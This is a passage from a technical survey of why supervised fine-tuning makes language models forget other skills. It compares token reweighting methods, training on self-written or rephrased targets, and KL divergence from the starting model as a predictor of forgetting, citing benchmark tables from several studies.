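| No preference | 0.01 → 0.027 | (none) | 0.01 → 0.0098 |

When the model is confident in a different token, the training step also lowers that token's probability, so the target's probability rises faster. The probability of "402" also rises faster, even though "402" is as wrong as "412".

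Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that SFT handles an unlikely target the same way whether the model was unsure or had a coherent alternative. The target may supply something new in the first case, but in the second it may be noise or just another way to say the same thing.

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a "confident conflict" as a token with low probability at a position where the model's entropy is low. Their hypothetical example is a label that calls a ball a "truncated icosahedron". Text from outside the model contains many confident conflicts, but the model's own samples rarely do, because it samples a token with 1% probability only 1% of the time.

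To test whether these tokens cause forgetting, they ran SFT but ignored the loss on every token in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability. Forgetting nearly disappeared on their benchmarks. They then replaced the cut-off with a continuous weight on each token's loss, equal to the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens divided by its maximum, $\ln 20$. The weight would be about 0.04 in the invoice case and 1 at the position with no preference.

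They trained three chat models on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions written by a much larger model, and tested them on mathematics and on three general benchmarks:

| Model | Maths: before / SFT / entropy-weighted | General: before / SFT / entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 / 69.4 / 69.3 | 81.1 / 76.5 / 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 / 66.5 / 65.5 | 84.8 / 81.6 / 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 40.1 / 39.4 | 76.6 / 70.6 / 72.7 |

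The row for the 32B model is the most convincing, because that model had a lot to learn and learned nearly all of it with about a third of the forgetting. Qwen3-4B gained barely a point in mathematics under either method, so it says little about whether the weighting preserves learning. Most of its forgetting under SFT also came from a single test of Chinese pronouns, which fell from 85.2 to 74.5. (The three general scores listed for that run average 76.8, not 76.5.)

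The proposed mechanism is less certain than the result. Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to very large gradients at confident conflicts, where the model is sure of a token other than the target. But for two equally unlikely targets, the gradient at the logits is at most 1.4 times as large when the model is sure of one alternative as when it has no preference among them. Any larger difference would have to arise deeper in the network, perhaps because other tasks use the parameters that produce the confident prediction.

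In a further run, they dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whether or not the target agreed with the model. The mathematics score was 65.6, compared with 69.3 with the sliding weight and 68.3 before training. They conclude that the model needs to learn something from the tokens where the target disagrees with it. That may be right, but failing to learn it would not push the score below where it started. Many of the dropped tokens were ones the model already predicted correctly, and training on them may have helped preserve what it could already do.

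The method preserves the model's confident predictions, including wrong ones. Diao and colleagues warn against using it to correct outdated facts or to deliberately override a belief. The same problem can arise when training a disposition. If the starting model confidently defends its sums, the token where an admission of error diverges from that defence is a confident conflict, and the weighting would remove nearly all of that token's training signal.

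### Weighting the loss by probability

Other methods ignore entropy and shrink the loss on every unlikely token. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), from Wu, Zhou and colleagues, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\ln p_t$$

The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the weight as a constant. The push on the target becomes $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1.

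Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, propose, uses the weight $p_t^{1/\tau}$ with a minimum value so that no token drops out entirely. They set $\tau$ to the median of the average token losses in the current batch. Whether a token counts as hard thus depends on the rest of the batch, and its weight can grow as the model learns. At $\tau = 1$, TALR without the minimum is the same as DFT. Lower values are harsher:

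| Probability of target | Push under SFT | Push under DFT | Push under TALR, $\tau = 0.5$, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Under SFT the 0.01 token pushes ten times as hard as the 0.9 token. DFT roughly reverses the ratio.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues justify the weight by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning, in which the model samples a response and gets a reward only if it matches the target exactly. The reward includes a factor of one over the response's probability, which they say makes gradients excessively large. But the model samples an unlikely response proportionally less often, so the factor cancels in the average and the push on a logit still stays below 1. Support for DFT therefore has to come from its results rather than from this derivation.

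After training on 100,000 worked solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.6% in mathematics with DFT and 18.0% with SFT, up from 15.9% before training. The 7B version rose from 21.3% to 37.2% with DFT, but only to 23.6% with SFT. DFT can do worse than SFT on other starting models. When Diao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on their own data, it scored 55.3 in mathematics with DFT and 66.5 with SFT, and it forgot slightly more with DFT.

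DFT's weighting hinders the learning of new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A name or date that the model hasn't learned is an unlikely token, so DFT gives it almost no weight. Lin and colleagues found the same kind of token in their data for medical calculations. In one example, the model gave high probability to most of the worked solution but not to the number in "conversion factor, 3 mme/mg". Across the dataset the median token had a probability close to 1, yet the models did poorly on the task before fine-tuning, so they probably had most to learn from the few unlikely tokens.

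TALR's effect also depends heavily on the learning rate. These are averages over three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters:

| Learning rate | Method | Medical calculations | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | SFT | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| 0.000005 | TALR | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.000001 | SFT | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| 0.000001 | TALR | 50.1% | 71.7% |

Lowering the learning rate recovered 31 points of general performance and reduced the medical task score by about two. TALR recovered 12 points of general performance at the higher rate. Adding it at the lower rate recovered less than three more, and the medical score fell by more than that. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar training text at a single, high learning rate could therefore overstate how much forgetting is unavoidable with unfamiliar text. Padmanabhan and colleagues, who trained on documents, found that TALR caused about as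 much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

Newer methods try to avoid down-weighting every unlikely token. *GFT* (2026) applies the probability weight only below a threshold and leaves the other tokens at full strength. Li and colleagues object that all these methods use weights of zero or more, which can shrink or enlarge an update but never reverse it. They run ordinary SFT, freeze the change it made, and then learn how strongly to apply that change for each token and each part of the network, allowing negative values. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this averaged 37.8% in mathematics, five points more than DFT in the same comparison.

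### Facts the model had never got right

If unlikely targets do damage, training on facts a model doesn't know should harm it more than training on facts it does. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, tested this on five LLaMA models from 2023 and 2024. They took facts about places from Wikipedia and had each model complete every fact in 21 phrasings, ten times per phrasing. They sorted the facts into five levels of mastery by the share of completions that were correct. They then fine-tuned on one level at a time, using between 60 examples and the full set, and tested on other facts.

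They report that accuracy peaked at 240 examples whatever the level. Their detailed scores for LLaMA-3-8B give a less uniform picture:

| Correct completions before training | Accuracy after 240 examples | Accuracy after 1,920 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 45.0% |
| Up to a quarter | 58.0% | 52.4% |
| A quarter to a half | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| A half to three quarters | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| More than three quarters | 54.0% | 55.2% |

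Extra examples seriously hurt accuracy only when the model had known the facts poorly or not at all. Extra examples of the best-known facts raised accuracy slightly, but training on moderately familiar facts gave the highest scores at both sizes.

Training on unfamiliar facts harmed the model's recall of facts it had known. After fine-tuning on 1,920 examples of facts it had never completed correctly (which Ye and colleagues call "barely mastered"), LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 83% of the best-known test questions, compared with 93% after the same number of examples of well-known facts. In both cases, it correctly answered fewer than 2% of test questions about facts it had never known. These scores don't show how many of the *training* facts the model learned, so they measure the harm of teaching unfamiliar facts but not the benefit.

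Ye and colleagues reversed much of the damage by resetting the parameters that had changed most to their original values. For the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts, resetting 20% of the parameters undid 92% of the total change and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8%, about the same as after training on 240 examples. Resetting 60% destroyed the performance of every model they tried.

Mastery differs slightly from the probability of a target, and it doesn't separate ignorance from confident error. A model that never names the right birthplace may spread its guesses over a hundred towns or give the same wrong one each time. If the model's guesses were scattered for most of the unknown facts, training on those facts did harm at positions where the entropy weighting of Diao and colleagues would have left the loss almost unchanged.

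## Targets the model wrote or rephrased itself

Together, two papers from 2024 argued that training a model on text that resembles its own teaches it the task better and does less damage to its other abilities. Ren, Wu and Liu reported that answers from language models could train a model better than human answers. They attributed part of the advantage to familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. Yang, Pang and colleagues had the model rephrase each reference answer before training on it, a method they called self-distillation.

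### Python exercises and competition mathematics

Wu and colleagues tested both claims, mainly on two small chat models from 2024, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 IT 2B. They trained each model on either MBPP (short Python exercises) or MATH (school competition problems). They then measured forgetting on whichever of the two the model had not trained on, as well as on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and database queries (BIRD). The main runs used LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices to add to them.

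Self-outputs and rephrases both had to reach the correct answer. The researchers kept the correct self-output with the lowest perplexity for each problem, so the model trained on its most predictable correct answers rather than typical ones. The self-outputs also covered fewer problems than the rephrases, since Llama produced a passing solution for 213 of the 374 MBPP training exercises and an acceptable rephrase for 327. Its average perplexity on the MBPP targets was 4.83 for the references, 1.69 for the rephrases and 1.16 for the self-outputs. On MATH, the averages were 2.45, 2.11 and 1.34.

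In a fourth condition, selective token masking, the model trained on the references but ignored the loss on every token with a perplexity above 2.5. If unlikely tokens cause the damage, removing them should work as well as having the model write its own answers. Each cell below gives the average change on the other tasks, then the change on the trained task, as a percentage of the starting score:

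| Model and task | References | Rephrases | Self-outputs | Masked references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MBPP | −38.2 / −21.8 | −3.2 / −4.7 | −8.1 / +5.7 | +0.4 / 0.0 |
| Gemma, MATH | −36.7 / −22.8 | −14.1 / −28.8 | −1.7 / +9.1 | −2.9 / +7.8 |
| Llama, MBPP | −34.7 / −2.2 | −5.3 / −9.6 | +3.1 / +1.6 | −0.2 / +3.2 |
| Llama, MATH | −14.1 / −17.8 | −1.1 / +4.8 | +0.3 / +9.6 | −0.3 / +6.4 |

Fine-tuning on familiar text did less damage in every row, but its effect on the trained task depended on how the researchers had made the text. Targets the model wrote itself always improved performance on that task, while targets it rephrased lowered performance in three cases out of four, twice to below the level reached with the references.

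In another experiment, Wu and colleagues separated the effect of familiarity from that of correctness by training Llama on MBPP programs it had written itself. All of the programs passed their tests in one run, three quarters in a second and none in a third. Llama's MBPP score was 59.3% before training and 60.6%, 59.3% and 56.1% after the three runs, so it fell as the share of correct programs fell. Its scores on science questions and word problems barely differed between the runs and were higher than before training in all three. Training only on failed programs didn't harm those abilities, presumably because the model might well have written such programs anyway.

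Other models fit the pattern less well. Judging from the raw scores, training Mistral 7B Instruct on MBPP references improved its performance on the four other tasks by 4.9% on average, while training on self-outputs lowered it by 0.9%. All four kinds of target lowered its MBPP score. Training on the references also improved Gemma 2 9B's performance on the other tasks by 4.7%. So for two of the five models that Wu and colleagues trained on MBPP, training on the references caused no forgetting on average.

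### A baseline that failed at its own task

Training on correct reference solutions made both Llama and Gemma worse at the task they were trained on. This suggests a badly chosen training setup as much as unsuitable text, and the learning rate is the most obvious possible cause. The main MBPP runs used a learning rate of 0.00002. When Wu and colleagues lowered it to 0.0000001, Llama's forgetting fell from 34.7% to 1.6% and its MBPP score rose by 1.3%. Gemma's forgetting fell from 38.2% to 4.7%, but no learning rate they tried improved its MBPP score.

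At the lower rate, masking still did better on Llama, with gains of 1.4% on the other tasks and 2.2% on MBPP, but its advantage in forgetting shrank from 35 points to 3. Wu and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that masking makes training less sensitive to the learning rate, and their results support this well. With masking, Llama's average on the other tasks fell by no more than 0.2% at any of six learning rates.

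The gains on MBPP are also small enough to be noise. The test set has 378 problems, so Llama's 3.2% gain with masking means it solved 231 instead of 224. Gemma solved 193 both before and after training, as it would have if it had learned nothing. In another run, the researchers trained Llama on the unmasked references but added a small KL divergence penalty for moving away from the starting model. This nearly matched masking, with scores falling by 0.2% on the other tasks and rising by 2.2% on MBPP. The reported weight change in that run is zero. If the weights really stayed the same, noise alone can add five problems to Llama's score.

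The best test of the perplexity explanation is to mask the same share of tokens but choose them differently. Wu and colleagues masked about a quarter of the tokens in each case. The figures are the average change on the other tasks after MBPP training:

| Tokens masked | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −34.7% |
| Lowest perplexity | −7.9% | −33.0% |
| Random | −8.6% | −40.4% |
| Highest perplexity | +0.4% | −0.2% |

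Llama's results fit the explanation, since only masking the unlikely tokens helped. On Gemma, masking any quarter of the tokens removed more than three quarters of the forgetting, which is strange because the lowest-perplexity tokens contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The −38.2% may partly reflect one unstable run, and the paper gives three different figures for that run's change on MBPP (−15.5%, −21.8% and −25.2%). Even so, masking the unlikely tokens worked best on both models, and a few of them seem to matter most. On Gemma, masking the 6% of tokens with a probability below 1 in 1,000 reduced forgetting to 2.9%.

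Masking may protect a model largely by training it less. Wu and colleagues measured the overall size (the L2 norm) of the change in weights after MBPP training:

| Targets | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| References | 17.75 | 5.69 |
| Rephrases | 7.31 | 5.78 |
| Self-outputs | 6.53 | 4.03 |
| Masked references | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Larger weight changes went with more forgetting in Llama, but not in Gemma. Rephrases changed Gemma's weights slightly more than references did, yet it forgot 3% with rephrases and 38% with references. In another run, Llama trained on the references under strong weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining training. Its weights changed by 0.54, about as much as with masking, but it still forgot 11%. The direction of the change must therefore matter as well as its size, and unlikely tokens seem to push the weights in more harmful directions.

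Some of the measured forgetting may be a change of format. The scoring code for GSM8K looks for the final number after a row of hash signs. Mistral answered 31.7% of these problems correctly before training and none after training on MATH references. A model that had only become worse at arithmetic would still get some right. Forgetting also depends on what the researchers test. The learning rate that lowered Gemma's performance on the four benchmarks by 38% raised its score for following instructions from 57.6% to 60.2%.

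### Perplexity across many models and datasets

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape ...*, looked for a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned 12 base models, which had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The models had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from English, Chinese and Japanese developers. The team took 1,000 examples from each of ten English datasets and also varied the method and dataset size, for a total of 1,070 runs. The main results cover ten of the models on 12 benchmarks.

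Harada and colleagues compared each dataset's perplexity under a base model with the average change in that model's scores after training. Lower perplexity went with larger gains "in many tasks and models", but their text gives no coefficient for this relation, so its strength is hard to judge. For topic similarity between a dataset and a benchmark, they report a coefficient of 0.112, which is weak and not statistically significant. Length also mattered only modestly. They conclude that low perplexity is a better guide to gains than topic similarity.

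However, ten datasets give only ten points per model, and these datasets differ in almost every way. Three of them come from FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks, and training on FLAN hurt most benchmarks. Examples average 22 words in one of the three, compared with 397 in UltraChat, a set of dialogues between two copies of ChatGPT. Short answers tend to have a high perplexity per token. They also teach a model to reply briefly, which is likely to lower its scores on the two benchmarks where another model grades whole replies. Brevity could therefore produce much of the correlation even if familiarity had no effect.

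These base models also have no assistant style yet, so low perplexity under one means that a text resembles something in its pretraining data, not necessarily what a finished chat model would say. The study supports a general preference for familiar text, but it doesn't test text that the model wrote itself.

Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation* by keeping the problems the same and changing only the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on three versions of a mathematics dataset, each with 2 million tokens of answers. The answers were either the full reasoning of R1, a much larger model, R1's final solutions alone, or Qwen's own solutions, filtered for correctness. Qwen's own solutions gave the best results in mathematics and preserved the most coding ability, while R1's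 full reasoning gave the worst results.

This rules out differences in subject, but the answers still differ in ways other than familiarity. R1's reasoning is far longer than its solutions, so the same number of tokens probably covers fewer problems, and a model with 3 billion parameters may not be able to use such long reasoning. The filter also checked Qwen's solutions, and the comparison with R1's text doesn't separate the effect of that check from the effect of familiarity.

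### A minimum distance for new content

All these experiments involve skills that the model already had to some extent. A new fact is different, and the reason can be written down exactly. Let $A$ be the set of all responses that contain what the developer wants to teach, such as a correct solution or a statement of the new fact. Let $p(A)$ be the probability that the starting model gives such a response to the training prompt. For any source $q$ that writes only responses in $A$,

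$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\ln p(A) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid A)\big)$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid A)$ is the model's own distribution restricted to responses in $A$ and renormalized. The formula follows because any response $y$ in $A$ has probability $p(y) = p(A)\,p(y \mid A)$, so $\log p(y) = \log p(A) + \log p(y \mid A)$.

The term $-\ln p(A)$ depends only on the content, and it is the whole divergence for the model's own filtered samples. The remaining term depends on how the source expresses that content. Rephrasing can shrink only this second term, so the divergence is always at least $-\ln p(A)$. This minimum is small for a problem that the model solves half the time. For a new fact that the model would state once in a million responses, it is 13.8 nats, however natural the wording.

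A rephrase can lower a sentence's average perplexity while leaving a new fact just as surprising to the model. Suppose a news report says that a company has moved its head office to Tampere, and the starting model gives "Tampere" a probability of 0.0001, for a surprisal of 9.2 nats. In a 30-token sentence whose other tokens average 1 nat each, the perplexity is 3.6. If a rephrase of the same length lowers that average to 0.3 nats, the perplexity falls to 1.8, but "Tampere" still has a surprisal of 9.2 nats and now accounts for 51% of the sentence's total, up from 24%.

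Padmanabhan and colleagues included rephrasing in their experiments on teaching models from documents. One of their collections has 5,000 invented news-style passages about changes in the world. The other has 3,226 biomedical documents. The starting model rewrote each document, and training then used the rewritten version. Here are the scores for following instructions:

| Model | Before | News | News, rephrased | Biomedical | Biomedical, rephrased |
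|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.7 | 64.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7 | 65.8 | 63.9 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.3 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 85.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 75.5 | 49.9 | 87.9 | 86.9 |

Rephrasing made instruction following worse in all eight comparisons. The drop was largest for Qwen3-8B on news, but the same model lost only a point on the biomedical documents. Results for other skills were mixed. On news, for example, Qwen2.5-3B kept more of its coding ability with rephrased text (67.1 instead of 56.1), while Llama kept less. Rephrasing helped two of the four models learn the news and hindered the other two. All four learned less from the rephrased biomedical documents.

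The minimum distance explains why rephrasing couldn't remove the problem, but not why it often made things worse. Padmanabhan and colleagues don't report perplexities for the rephrased documents, so these may not have been much closer to the models' own distributions. They also trained on the rephrased documents at the learning rate that worked best for the originals, and a lower rate made a large difference. Trained on the original news at a lower rate, Qwen3-8B scored 32.6 on the new facts and 83.7 on following instructions. Trained on the rephrased news at the higher rate, it scored 32.2 on the facts but only 49.9 on instructions.

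The form of the text may also matter. In three of the four models, the more a skill had improved between the base model and the finished chat model, the more fine-tuning on documents damaged it, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98. The correlation for the fourth, Qwen3-8B, was 0.56. Padmanabhan and colleagues infer that fine-tuning pushes the model back towards its state before it became an assistant. Rephrasing a news report would not necessarily prevent this, because the new version still has no user and no question.

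### Useful corrections and copied style

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how much distance rephrasing removes when the model has some of the skill. They gave a model ten attempts at each of about 48,000 mathematics problems and kept a correct answer if there was one. For the remaining problems, they showed the model the reference solution and gave it another ten attempts to solve the problem in its own way. If those failed too, they kept the reference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60% of the problems unaided and another 24% after seeing the reference.

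These are the average total surprisals of the answers, in nats:

| Model | Problems solved | Reference | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Unaided | 184 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | With the reference in view | 281 | 259 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Unaided | 193 | 128 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | With the reference in view | 342 | 303 |

Qwen's unaided answers had less than half the surprisal of the references, but its rewritten answers had only 8% less. Llama's unaided answers had 34% less and its rewritten answers 11% less. These figures are totals, so differences in length could explain part of any gap. Still, a rephrase appears to lie much closer to the reference than to the model's unaided answer, at least on problems the model can't solve alone.

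Accuracy gains did not closely track these reductions in surprisal. With DFT, which weights each token's loss by its probability, Qwen averaged 36.6% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on the references. Replacing only the references for problems it had solved unaided raised this to 38.8%. Replacing only those for problems it had solved with help raised it to 38.4%, although this changed fewer than half as many answers and lowered their surprisal only slightly. Replacing both sets gave 42.0%. Something other than surprisal must have contributed, perhaps a clearer order of steps.

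Ordinary SFT also benefited from the mixed set, which raised Llama's average from 15.4% to 19.1%, while training on the references lowered it to 11.4%. Zhao and colleagues sampled the test answers at a temperature of 1, which penalises a model with a spread-out distribution, so training on a model's more predictable answers may have reduced random slips as well as taught mathematics. They didn't test for forgetting.

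Rephrased targets remain unlikely under the model's own distribution because the model copies phrases from the reference in its context. The training prompt doesn't include the reference, so those phrases may be very unlikely given that prompt.

*Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rephrase that stays close to the reference solution. The problem is to count the vertical asymptotes of $y = 2/(x^2+x-6)$. Unaided, the model sets each factor of the denominator to zero and finds $x = 2$ and $x = -3$, but then wrongly treats 2 as a zero of the numerator too and answers 1. Its rephrase reaches the correct answer, 2, but copies much of the reference almost word for word, including a remark about the numerator being "always nonzero". The model needed to correct only one step, but the copied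 sentences also trained it to write like the reference.

The researchers tried to keep the corrections and drop the copied style. At each position, they listed the model's six most probable tokens when it was given the reference, starting with the most probable. They chose the first token on the list that had a probability above 0.2 under the same model *without* the reference. If none qualified, they kept the top token, assuming the solution needed it.

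In ordinary rephrases by Llama 3.2 3B, 10.6% of tokens had a perplexity above 2.5, rising from 9.1% on easy problems to 12.9% on hard ones. Token selection lowered the overall share to 4.1%, and the share above 5 from 5.9% to 0.75%. A perplexity of 5 is a probability of 0.2, so the remaining 0.75% are the tokens for which none of the six candidates qualified. Most of the very unlikely tokens in a rephrase therefore seem replaceable without losing the correct answer. This only roughly separates style from reasoning, since Zhang and colleagues identify style by the model's probabilities and did not have people judge which tokens carried the reasoning.

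Their results also test masking on a newer model. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B, which they trained and tested on each task separately:

| Targets | MATH | MBPP | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.0 | 61.4 | 88.0 |
| Ordinary rephrases | 67.0 | 53.2 | 88.8 |
| Masking of unlikely tokens | 69.2 | 55.6 | 88.4 |
| Token selection | 70.2 | 63.2 | 89.6 |

Both rephrasing and masking made the model considerably worse at Python, while token selection improved it slightly. These results fit the view that copied style does harm and that some unlikely tokens are worth learning. The evidence that some unlikely tokens are worth learning is weaker, because when no candidate qualified, using the unaided model's most likely token instead of the reference-guided one lowered Llama's MATH score only from 41.6 to 40.8. The experiments did not test forgetting separately.

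Some rephrases are wrong, and training on text close to the model's own output doesn't help much if the model can't produce a good version of the example. When Koh and colleagues asked small Qwen models to restate examples of tool use, accuracy fell to about 60%, and 8.2% of the answers left out the reasoning. A related method, in which a model learns from its own predictions made with the worked example in context, preserved other skills slightly better than SFT on the originals across models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. But it raised the average score on the new tasks only from 34.2 to 44.1, while SFT raised it to 52.2.

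The most direct evidence that distance itself affects forgetting comes from *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They add a small LoRA adapter to the starting model and use reinforcement learning to train it as a rewriter, which receives both the question and the reference answer. A rewrite gets a reward only if its answer is correct and another model judges its reasoning sound. The reward is larger if the starting model assigns the rewrite a higher probability given only the question, and if the rewrite differs in meaning from other rewrites of the same answer. If the final rewrite fails the check, fine-tuning uses the original reference.

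For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the average scores in mathematics and on general benchmarks were:

| Targets | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| References | 21.8 | 37.3 |
| Rephrases from a fixed prompt | 19.8 | 40.3 |
| Own solutions, with rephrases for the rest | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Trained rewriter | 21.1 | 43.2 |

The rewriter preserved most of the mathematics gain with about a quarter of the forgetting. When the researchers removed only the reward for familiarity, the general score fell from 43.2 to 39.4, slightly below that of ordinary rephrases. This test comes closer to changing distance while holding content fixed than a comparison of different datasets does. However, the procedure rewards low average surprisal, so it also favours text that is more predictable than the model's own typical output. In addition, 75% of the rewriter's outputs passed the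 check, compared with 66% of ordinary rephrases, so its training set contained fewer of the original references. This could explain part of its advantage over ordinary rephrases.

Wang and colleagues then applied a rewriter trained only on mathematics to questions from medical licensing exams, on which the starting model scored 50.2. Training on the references raised the exam score to 64.8 but lowered the general score by 21%. Ordinary rephrases raised the exam score to only 58.5, with a general loss of 15%, while the rewriter's versions raised it to 63.9 with a general loss of 4%. These questions depend on factual knowledge, but the model could already answer half of them. In contrast, the models of Padmanabhan and colleagues started no better than guessing on the invented news, scoring between 15 and 26 on four-option multiple-choice questions.

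## Divergence from the starting model as a predictor of forgetting

The distances in the previous sections describe the training text, so a developer can measure them before training. They can differ widely from how far training moves the model. For example, a model trained on very unfamiliar text at a tiny learning rate hardly moves, while a model trained for many passes on a few hundred of its own answers can end up reproducing them word for word.

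If SFT worked perfectly, the tuned model would have the same distribution as the source of the targets, q, so its reverse KL from the starting model, p, would equal the distance of the data, KL(q||p). In practice, training usually stops before that point and uses only a finite sample from the source.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the model has diverged from the starting model, and that measuring this divergence on the new task's prompts is enough to predict forgetting. If they are right, a developer could estimate the damage to a model's other abilities without testing them.

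### Estimating how far a model has moved

The method is the same as for the distance of the data: sample responses from one model and average the difference in log-probability. The samples come from the starting model for forward KL and from the tuned model for reverse KL. Write $a$ for the model that wrote response $y$, $b$ for the other model, and

$$\ell = \ln a(y \mid x) - \ln b(y \mid x)$$

for the difference on one whole response. The plain average of $\ell$ is often called k1, and it has two common alternatives, k2 and k3.

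The table compares them on two changes from earlier examples. The small change moves the probabilities of three tokens from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The large change raises how often a model admits its mistake from 1% to 50% of the time. The samples come from the starting model, and the figures in brackets are standard deviations for a single sample.

| Estimator | Value for one sample | Small change | Large change |
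|---|---|---|---|
| True forward KL | | 0.085 | 0.64 |
| k1 | $\ell$ | 0.085 (0.39) | 0.64 (0.46) |
| k2 | $\ell^2/2$ | 0.080 (0.05) | 0.31 (0.74) |
| k3 | $e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$ | 0.085 (0.08) | 0.64 (4.47) |

k1 is unbiased, but it is noisy when the models are close, because positive and negative values mostly cancel. k2 is never negative and has little noise for small changes, but it is biased, and for the large change it gives less than half the true value. k3 is also never negative, and it is unbiased because $e^{-\ell}$ is the ratio $b/a$, which averages 1 over samples from $a$. Its weakness is a response that has become far more probable. An admission has a k3 value of 45, while an evasion has a value of 0.19. A set of 100 samples contains no admission 37% of the time, and k3 then gives 0.19 instead of 0.64.

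As before, comparing the two models' full next-token distributions at every position reduces the noise:

$$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim a}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(a(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,b(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

This estimate remains unbiased, and its only remaining noise comes from sampling the responses. The prefixes $y_{<t}$ have to come from $a$. If they come from the training targets instead, the sum measures how much the model has changed on text that neither version may be likely to write. Researchers also differ in whether they sum or average over positions. An average of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 50-token answer and 100 nats over a 1,000-token solution.

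### The evidence for the law

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning, in which the model samples responses, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Their main algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

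They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and trained a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters to pick up a can. They made dozens of versions with different training settings, then compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and SFT could reach between performance on the new task and scores on unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores barely changed as the model learned. With SFT, every gain on the new task came with lower benchmark scores, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

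The two methods in this comparison also trained on text from different sources. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry, while reinforcement learning used the model's own answers. A further experiment on chemistry helps explain the difference in forgetting. One version sampled from the current model at every step and trained only on the correct responses, without lowering the probability of the wrong ones. It forgot about as little as GRPO. Another version used fixed answers from outside the model and did lower the probability of wrong ones, and its results resembled those of SFT. The benefit therefore came from training on fresh samples of the model's own text, and didn't require penalizing wrong responses.

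To search for a single predictor of forgetting, the researchers needed far more runs than were practical with language models. They built a toy task in which a small network sees an image of a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on both this task and recognising items of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT run used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another used 0 or 4, chosen at random, for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones.

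When they plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digit task, the results of both SFT labellings and of reinforcement learning fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, which means that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. They repeated the fit with other measures of change:

| Measure of change | R² in the toy task |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
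| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Outputs, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Weights, L1 norm | 0.34 |

In the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71, and the researchers attribute the shortfall to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They don't report how well other measures predicted forgetting in these models, so we can't tell whether KL was the best predictor. Activations did differ between the models tuned with reinforcement learning and those tuned with SFT. The researchers scored whether paragraphs with similar activations in the starting model stayed similar in the tuned one. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, at about the same accuracy on the new task.

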